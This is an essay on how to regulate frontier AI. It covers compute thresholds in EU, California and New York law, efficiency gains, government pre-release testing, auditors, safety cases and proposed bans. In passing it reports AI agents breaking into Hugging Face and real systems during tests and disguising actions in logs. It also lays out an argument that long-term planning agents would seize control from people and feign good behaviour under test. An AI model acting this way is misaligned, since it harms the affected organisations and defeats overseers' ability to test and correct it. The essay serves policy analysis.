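A law that regulates AI must define it. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, written when hardly any laws dealt specifically with AI, found no definition that even experts agreed on. People define intelligence through human abilities such as reasoning, learning and self-awareness, which are themselves hard to define, and the leading textbook listed eight definitions of AI. Definitions based on particular tasks don't last, because people stop treating a task as proof of intelligence once computers can do it. Scherer settled for defining AI as machines that perform tasks that would require intelligence if a human did them, and admitted that this was circular.

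Scherer also explained why regulators would struggle to act before a system exists. AI research can be discreet, since it may need little physical infrastructure, and diffuse, since dozens of people in different places can contribute to one project. It can be discrete, with people designing the components separately and without coordinating. It can also be opaque, because outsiders may be unable to detect a system's harmful features. Acting after the harm might not work either, since designers may not foresee what an autonomous machine does and may be unable to stop it. Scherer proposed making certification optional and rewarding it with lower legal risk. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability for harm, while makers of uncertified ones would be liable even if they had taken every precaution.

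Only part of this description fits today's most capable systems. Training one takes large data centres, so it is hardly discreet or diffuse. Scherer expected this and thought the growing role of large corporations would make AI easier to regulate. But the systems are still opaque, as the blind audits and the incidents of 2026 show. Legislators who wanted to cover the most dangerous systems could see how large a training run was, but not how dangerous the resulting system would be.

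### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens. During the run, the developer can measure it from records of chips and hours. An inspector with access to those records can check them against electricity bills or a cloud provider's invoices without understanding the model. Benchmark scores are much less convenient, since they exist only after training and depend on how hard the testers tried.

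Compute is also a rough guide to capability, and a high threshold exempts small companies. Suppose a developer rents chips that can perform 10^15 operations per second, achieves 40% of that speed, and pays $2 per chip per hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 69 million chip-hours, or about 32,000 chips running for three months, and cost about $140 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 3,200 chips for the same time and cost about $14 million.

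When the first thresholds appeared in 2023, outsiders estimated that GPT-4, then the leading model, had taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A threshold of 10^26 was therefore meant for the next generation of models, while a threshold of 10^25 would also cover GPT-4.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must by law consider when it reviews the state's definitions each year. Developers should be able to find out before training whether the law will cover them, the determination should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Compute does well on all these criteria, at least in theory.

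### The thresholds and their status

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can add models below the threshold | Duties in force since August 2025 |
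| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Most duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 operations | A similar revenue condition, added by amendment | Takes effect in January 2027 |

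The EU's rule formally covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its benchmark results or number of users. Developers of designated models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

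President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, along with how they protected the model weights and what their safety tests found. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, because a narrow model might help someone design a pathogen even if it isn't large. Both thresholds were to apply only until officials set better technical criteria, but President Trump revoked the order before they did.

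The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have imposed heavier duties, requiring developers to be able to shut a covered model down completely and barring them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A model had to exceed both the compute threshold and the $100 million cost threshold to be covered, so the bill would have covered fewer models of a given size as computing became cheaper. A state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year from 2027.

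SB 53, which replaced it a year later, mainly requires disclosure. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started training, such a model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Companies only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the state's Attorney General enforces these duties through civil penalties.

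New York's legislature passed a somewhat different bill in June 2025. Its first version also covered models that cost more than $5 million to produce and had learned from a frontier model's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of state laws, also lists Illinois among the states that have enacted such rules. Some bills elsewhere don't use compute at all. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes one in Michigan that would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Spending is easier to audit than compute, but it is even less closely related to what a model can do.

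### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom's main stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. It would have imposed strict rules on a large model doing something trivial and none on a small model making critical decisions.

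Both objections are right that a compute threshold misclassifies some models. A small model trained on biological data could be dangerous but fall below the threshold, and SB 1047 had no equivalent of the lower threshold that Biden's order set for such models. A huge model that only summarises emails could be covered despite posing little risk. But regulating by use instead would miss models that cause harm before anyone uses them for a regulated purpose, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

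Newsom signed SB 53 the following year, with the same threshold of 10^26. This is not quite a contradiction, because SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers, so covering a harmless model by mistake burdens its developer less. But both laws are equally likely to miss a dangerous model.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, since some models trained with a lot of compute are harmless and some trained with little could be dangerous. They would therefore use compute only to select models for closer examination, and tests of those models would determine what precautions their developers must take. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned from academic experts after the veto, also describes compute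 as an "initial filter" and recommends combining it with other measures.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast to support a fixed threshold. For example, Falcon 180B, released in 2023, did worse on standard benchmarks than Llama 3 8B, released the next year. By the usual approximation, training Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP (180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens), and training Llama took 7 × 10^23 (8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens), less than a fifth as much. Hooker also said that governments had offered little justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26, and that counting operations gets complicated when developers build one model from another. If governments must use compute, Hooker would prefer a threshold that changes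 as the field does, alongside a broader index of risk.

The two sides agree about most of the facts. Heim and Koessler also expect better algorithms to weaken the link between a fixed threshold and a given level of risk, and also favour updating it. They disagree mainly about whether a crude filter is better than none, which depends on the errors it makes. If the filter selects a harmless model, later tests can clear it after some delay, but a dangerous model that it misses isn't tested further, and the error may go unnoticed until the model does harm. A first filter should therefore be set low enough to catch nearly every dangerous model, even if most of the models it catches are harmless. The American threshold was set high, mainly to avoid burdening smaller companies.

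In 2025, people expected a high threshold to eventually cover too many models. The law firm Orrick, in its guide to SB 53, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), warned of "scope creep" as cheaper computing and heavy investment took more models past 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. For a moving threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast was about 15 models a year.

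These forecasts cover how many models will be above a threshold, but not how capable the models below it will be. A moving threshold could make that problem worse. If one company did an enormous training run, the threshold would rise for everyone, including a more efficient company with a better model.

### More capability from the same training compute

Consider a model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters, trained on 5 × 10^13 tokens. Active parameters are those the model uses for any one token, which in many current designs is only a fraction of the total. Pretraining takes

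6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

Training a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP uses six times the EU's threshold but only 60% of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but if it had never started a larger training run, it would have no duties under SB 53. If it then spent another 5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and SB 53 would apply.

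Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. If efficiency triples every year, a result that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after about 2.1 years. At that rate, a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order in October 2023 would take only about 3 × 10^24 in December 2026, below even the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Tripling is a reasonable assumption, though the true rate is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Ho and colleagues later made a similar estimate with their capability index and got a higher figure, though it was still broadly consistent with earlier work. The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a 60-fold gain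 each year, which would shorten the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 to less than seven months. A commenter objects that this result depends mainly on models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used vast amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less.

That objection is persuasive if the aim is to measure progress in the best training methods. But a regulator may care more about how soon another company could reproduce a capable model cheaply, even if the original was trained inefficiently, and the faster rate is relevant to that question.

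The gains also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, where a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25 FLOP. If many improvements work like this, someone with few chips benefits less from them than a large company does. The tripling example is therefore more reliable for models just below a threshold than for models far below it.

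SB 53 includes the compute used for reinforcement learning but counts every operation equally, although some add far more capability than others. Pretraining loss would be no better in this respect, because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can produce a capable model with compute well below any of the thresholds. Suppose the model in the first example writes 10^13 tokens of training text for a student with 2 × 10^10 parameters. Training the student takes 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing the text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the total is still 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's threshold. That total excludes the 6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model. The first version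 of New York's RAISE Act was the only one of these rules to address distillation directly.

None of the thresholds counts the computation a model uses when it answers. If the model in the first example writes ten million tokens of reasoning on a hard task, it uses about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of its training compute, but it may solve a problem that it would fail with a short answer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the usual limits on an agent's computation changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the best models seem to be improving. A regulator could estimate how much computation a developer will use in training, but not how much a future customer will use.

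### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company used. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report of his statement, says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less. These models included ones that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't get much larger.

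This is strong evidence that a threshold of 10^26 is too high to cover every frontier model. Anthropic had little reason to understate its compute, since it was arguing for a stricter rule that would cover more of its own models. But it did not publish figures for individual models, so outsiders cannot tell which ones were below the threshold or by how much.

People began to argue about this within hours. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the statement to mean that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN added that McCandlish had confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, which makes it comparable with the total in SB 53. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about the economics of large training runs, replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so the company's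 largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, as could Opus 5.5. Nesov thought the models below the threshold were probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0.

Nesov's reading fits the wording better, but it still leaves highly capable models below the threshold, possibly including Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of that model was responsible for the first of Anthropic's break-ins.

Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. After the disclosure, Nesov suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 by the usual approximation. A well-informed outsider had been wrong by a factor of about four, and the correction moved the models from above California's threshold to below it. Lawmakers chose compute partly because outsiders could verify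 it, but companies keep the figures secret, so only outsiders with a legal right to see the records can do so.

The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements that would slow AI development by monitoring large collections of chips. backslashN worried that unmonitored chips might already be enough to train a dangerous model, or might soon be. Nesov was less pessimistic, because the most dangerous capabilities may still take more compute. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods developed since are three times as efficient, an equally capable model would take 10^26 FLOP. But these are guesses about one company's unpublished numbers, and another threefold improvement would reduce that to about 3 × 10^25.

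### What it means for California and New York

Some duties in SB 53 apply to a company as a whole, and others apply to particular models. A company becomes a frontier developer by starting a single training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations. If its revenue is also above $500 million, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, and protect employees who report dangers. These company-wide duties continue even if its later models are smaller.

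The requirement to publish a transparency report, by contrast, depends on the model. A company must publish one when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP needs no report, however capable it is and whoever made it. The company's general duties are also narrower than they appear, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as risk from frontier models. A company's framework could probably ignore its most efficient models and still comply.

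The consequences for Anthropic are modest. "Most" implies that at least one of its 2026 models reached 10^26, so the company is presumably a large frontier developer with all the general duties. It also publishes long reports on models that the law may not cover. The gap matters more for a company that discloses only what the law requires. A company that has never started a training run above 10^26 has no duties under SB 53, even if its models are as capable as Claude.

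There is some uncertainty about how to count a model's training compute. SB 53 includes the compute that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", so if a model is built by continuing to train an older one, the older one's compute counts towards its total. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from Mythos 5, and it is unclear from the law's text whether any of the compute behind Mythos would then count towards Opus. McCandlish may also have counted compute differently from how a court would.

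The break-in at Hugging Face has become the standard example of what SB 53 missed. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, regards SB 53's narrow scope as a mistake. McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold. A lower threshold might not have been enough, though, because SB 53 also narrowly defines the incidents that companies must report. With few exceptions, someone must have been hurt, or a catastrophic risk must have materialised. One exception is for a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents did disguise actions in their logs, but lawyers could dispute whether that qualifies.

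New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will have much the same gap because it uses the same threshold. The EU already covers models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and the Commission could designate one below 10^25 if it recognised the danger. That power is useful only if someone has good evidence of the model's capability, which compute thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

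### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

Anthropic described the threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes that its training is more efficient and that more of its models therefore fall between the two thresholds. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research, not only the size of individual training runs.

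David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, takes the opposite view of who would bear the cost. In October he wrote that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations, which he attributes to Anthropic, "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Kumar and Manning's forecast gives this some support, and so does the price of a 10^25 run, about $14 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. The objection is much weaker if the rule also has a revenue condition like California's, which exempts smaller companies from most duties whatever they train. But the rule would then miss a small company with a dangerous model.

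California's Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027 on whether to change the definitions in SB 53. It stopped accepting public comments at the start of June, before the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Newsom ordered new safety rules in September, two years after the veto. The resulting recommendations include baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

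A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover many of the models that California's law now misses, but it would need regular revision too. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, a model that takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^25 in about 20 months.

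## Regulatory designs for unreliable detection

Lowering a compute threshold would bring more models under a law, but regulators would still have to decide what to do about them without knowing which are dangerous. How reliable their tests must be depends on what they do with the results.

### How much an unreliable test helps

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags about 58 models, of which 8 are dangerous, and lets 2 dangerous models pass. About six in seven flagged models are not dangerous, but the test is still informative, because a model that passes has about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1% before the test.

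If the test catches only 40% of the dangerous models, it flags about 54 models, 4 of them dangerous, and misses 6 dangerous ones. A regulator would struggle to notice the lower catch rate, because the number of alarms hardly changes and chance alone typically moves it by about seven. The catch rate for frontier models is unknown, because examiners have mostly measured it on properties that researchers planted.

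The right response also depends on how the harm from releasing a dangerous model compares with the harm from blocking a harmless one. Let R be the first divided by the second. Blocking the flagged models stops 8 dangerous models and about 50 harmless ones, so it is worthwhile if R is above 50/8, or about 6. Blocking all the others too would stop 2 more dangerous models and another 940 harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if R is above 470.

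| Catch rate | Models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Release everything if R is below | Ban everything if R is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58 | 2 | 6 | 470 |
| 40% | 54 | 6 | 12 | 157 |
| 5% (no better than chance) | 50 | 9 or 10 | 99 | 99 |

A worse test is useful over a smaller range of costs, which strengthens the case both for allowing release and for a ban. People who agree that detection is poor can therefore disagree about policy. Someone who thinks R is about 5 will want to let companies release their models and deal with any harm afterwards, while someone who thinks it is in the thousands will want a ban. All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real values.

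### Government testing before release

The United States adopted a voluntary version of government testing on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Under its terms, this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

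Under this design, a government agency has to detect one capability in a finished model. This is more direct than counting training compute, and it could catch an efficient model that falls below every compute threshold. Secret questions are also harder to train for. But a model dangerous only in biology would pass a hacking benchmark, and a low score might only mean that the testers failed to elicit the capability. Testing before release can also come too late, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests.

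Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much blunter power, sending Anthropic a letter that directed it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the likely authority as a 2018 export control law, which lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department had often used this power over chip shipments to China, but never so broadly.

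Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details, but that the company understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that withdrawing models over such narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government did this to every company. According to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reposted on 30 June, the department then lifted the controls, and the company planned to begin restoring access the next day.

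If Anthropic's account is right, this was a false positive, at least in the sense that the evidence did not distinguish Fable 5 from models that stayed on the market. It interrupted a service Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But the government has not published its reasons, and Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak seem trivial. An official told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which suggests a wider worry about the model's abilities. Six weeks later, Anthropic discovered that Mythos 5 had entered a real organisation's systems during a test. As far as outsiders know, officials had been considering what people could make the models do, not what the models might do by themselves.

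Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight but calls this decision arbitrary because it came after release and followed no formal testing or agreed threshold. Later releases were not much more transparent. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request and reportedly got approval for a broad launch by 8 July. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. The advocacy group ARI (2026) says the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria.

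Secrecy is especially harmful when detection is poor. An official who wants to hold back a particular company's model can nearly always find some worrying result, and the company cannot prove that its model is safe. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, warns of hypothetical cases in which a president favours a company he has invested in or gives one political party early access. But the administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, so people had reason to wonder about its motives.

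The best reply is to keep the power but constrain it. Officials could publish the threshold and their reasons while keeping the test questions secret, decide by a deadline, and let companies appeal to a court. Even the critics want some version of this. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review, and Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set by statute. A separate article in Just Security calls the government's benchmark a sturdy foundation for mandatory review.

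Delay would still have drawbacks. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, it said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. A predictable wait of 30 days seems tolerable for a model that might be used in attacks on hospitals and banks, but an open-ended wait is harder to justify. Axios' *AI+ Government* says case-by-case intervention creates uncertainty, which also affects companies whose models officials never stop.

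### Auditors who check the controls

Private auditors could take over some of this work from the government. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies will each form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They must have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start before there are standards to audit against, and no date has been set for them to finish.

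These auditors have to determine whether a company's controls work, which is easier than determining whether a model is dangerous. For example, they can check whether anyone reads the alerts or whether a test environment really has no internet access. Such checks might have been useful in 2026, when a misunderstanding with a contractor about internet access led to Anthropic's models reaching real systems. Even a good audit of controls can miss a danger that the controls were not designed for.

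Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct an audit or what makes an auditor independent. An auditor might have helped design the controls it reviews, or accept a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks, and customers could mistake its favourable report for a broad endorsement. Desai would require minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the auditors' work. Desai's company sells such audits and would benefit from these rules, but the objection does not depend on Desai's authority. Blind audits have shown that even diligent examiners can flag the wrong models, so an auditor who does not want to find problems will probably find very few.

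### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes laws that cover companies regardless of their models' properties. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Regulators would need to detect only spending, which accountants already measure. Covered companies would have duties that apply to all their risky AI work. These duties could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licences required of a nuclear power plant.

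Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law covering only models with known dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. This concern has become more important since they raised it, because developers' own records supplied most of the evidence about the incidents of 2026. They also argue that many risks do not come from any single model. A thief could steal a training method, dozens of small models could work together, or a weak model with knowledge of pathogens could assist a stronger one that lacks it. A rule about individual models would miss these risks.

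This approach also avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as new. A covered developer would regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems. It would report separately on any major decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whether it called that decision a release, an update or a new kind of training.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits this design well. A duty that began at release would not have applied to the test, but a duty on OpenAI to supervise all its risky work would have. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A failure inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, whereas a drug maker rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

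Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Banking regulators already deal with this by treating companies under common control as one, and the few companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide. The smaller developers that the law deliberately leaves out are a bigger problem. At the chip rental prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so a company could do six in a year for less than $1 billion. Salaries and failed experiments would use up much of the remaining budget, but better training methods will make such runs cheaper.

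Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many developers. They would invest heavily in making infrastructure resilient to attack, and still supervise the largest companies because those would have the most advanced systems. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Legislators could combine a spending threshold with a compute threshold, so that fewer small companies with dangerous models escape supervision. With or without that addition, the trigger only determines which companies to supervise, and someone must still find out whether their systems are dangerous.

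### Making the developer prove safety

Regulators could instead put the burden of proof on developers by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. For AI, a model whose risks nobody understands would stay off the market, and the regulator would not have to detect the danger itself.

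In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments that an AI model will not cause a catastrophe into four kinds. Each relies on a different kind of detection. A developer can argue that the model would be unable to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, which requires an upper limit on its capability. The developer can also argue that controls would stop the model, which requires evidence about the controls, or that the model would not try, which requires evidence about its propensity. The fourth argument is that other credible AI systems vouch for the model, which requires evidence that those systems are credible.

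The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it is unable to cause serious harm. For hacking, a developer would list the ways the model might cause such harm and choose tasks that anyone using those methods would have to be able to do. Examiners would then try hard to get the model to do the tasks. If it still failed, the developer would conclude that the model couldn't cause harm in those ways. The conclusion is wrong if the list leaves out a method, if the tasks are harder than the real attack, or if the examiners fail to draw out what the model can do. If the argument has five such steps, each with an independent 95% chance of holding, the whole argument has only a 77% chance of holding.

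A developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm once the model can carry out serious attacks, as Mythos Preview can. The developer then has to rely on controls, which are easier to check because they are partly human-written software. Someone can prove that a sandbox never opens a network connection, or measure how quickly a monitor stops a misbehaving agent. The remaining argument, that a model would not try to cause harm, has the weakest evidence, because tests may show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

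OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes them as evidence-based arguments and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The first review improves on rules that begin at release. OpenAI also wrote that it can now halt a training job's output within 35 seconds, which a reviewer can check. But OpenAI both makes the argument and decides whether it is good enough.

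People who expect to conclude that something is safe can write a long, detailed safety case without discovering that they are wrong. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

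A regulator could reduce this bias by giving an opposing team access to the weights and logs and asking it to refute the case, although that team would be as limited as the examiners in the blind audits. Deciding how much certainty to demand is harder. A strict standard might block every frontier model, since nobody can currently prove that such a model is safe, and a lenient standard would add paperwork without stopping much. Regulators could demand more certainty as the possible harm grows, so that a developer could release a modest improvement on weaker evidence than it would need for a model that could attack a power grid.

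### Prohibiting agents that nobody can test

Some researchers think that no test or argument could be good enough for certain agents. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. The other three authors of the article, which appeared in *Science*, are Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. They are most worried about agents trained by reinforcement learning that plan over long periods far better than people do. The argument goes roughly as follows:

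1. The agent chooses whatever plan it expects to bring the most reward over a long period.
2. People can withhold the reward, so the agent expects more of it if it can take control away from them.
3. If a test gives the agent no real chance to do so, it gains by behaving well, and the examiners learn little about what it would do with a real chance.
4. If a test does give the agent a real chance, the examiners may lose control of it.

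A test therefore cannot be both safe and informative. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, presents this dilemma as the central problem of testing such systems.

An examiner might escape the dilemma by giving the agent a fake opportunity to misbehave. If the agent could not tell that the opportunity was fake, the test could be both safe and informative. Current models still make many mistakes about whether they are being tested, so fakes can still work. They would work less well on a very patient agent, as a long-term planner might be, because it could behave well until it was almost certain that an opportunity was real.

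Evidence from current models also counts against part of the argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face long before they could have escaped human control for good, and the attack could not have raised their scores. They did not hide their tendencies as a consistent planner would, and people learned a lot from watching them. Cohen and colleagues could convincingly reply that their argument concerns more capable agents, and that good behaviour in a weaker agent may not last as it becomes stronger. The argument succeeds for agents as capable and consistent as it assumes, but it gives no way to tell when real agents will become like that.

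A ban would therefore depend on detection too. Regulators would have to recognise that a system can plan over a long period well enough to be dangerous, and formal tests for agency have hardly been tried outside toy environments. Controls on resources avoid this difficulty because they stop anyone from assembling the chips needed for such an agent, whatever its goals, but they would also block harmless systems. The proposed ban would have affected few products in 2024, but by 2026 companies were competing to sell agents that can work on one task for a day or more, so a broad ban would affect their main business.

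### Low caps and research bans

If nobody can tell how much compute makes a model dangerous, a regulator can set a limit far below any plausible danger threshold. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This limit would have allowed GPT-3 but not GPT-4. It would leave a wide margin so that a forecast could be wrong by a large factor without causing a disaster.

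The margin shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP today, a hundred times the cap. If efficiency triples every year, the same model will fit under the cap after log(100)/log(3), or about 4.2 years. If efficiency rises 60-fold a year, as one disputed estimate suggests, that will take little more than a year. A cap alone would mainly delay dangerous models, so Scher and colleagues would also ban some research, including work on more efficient training methods.

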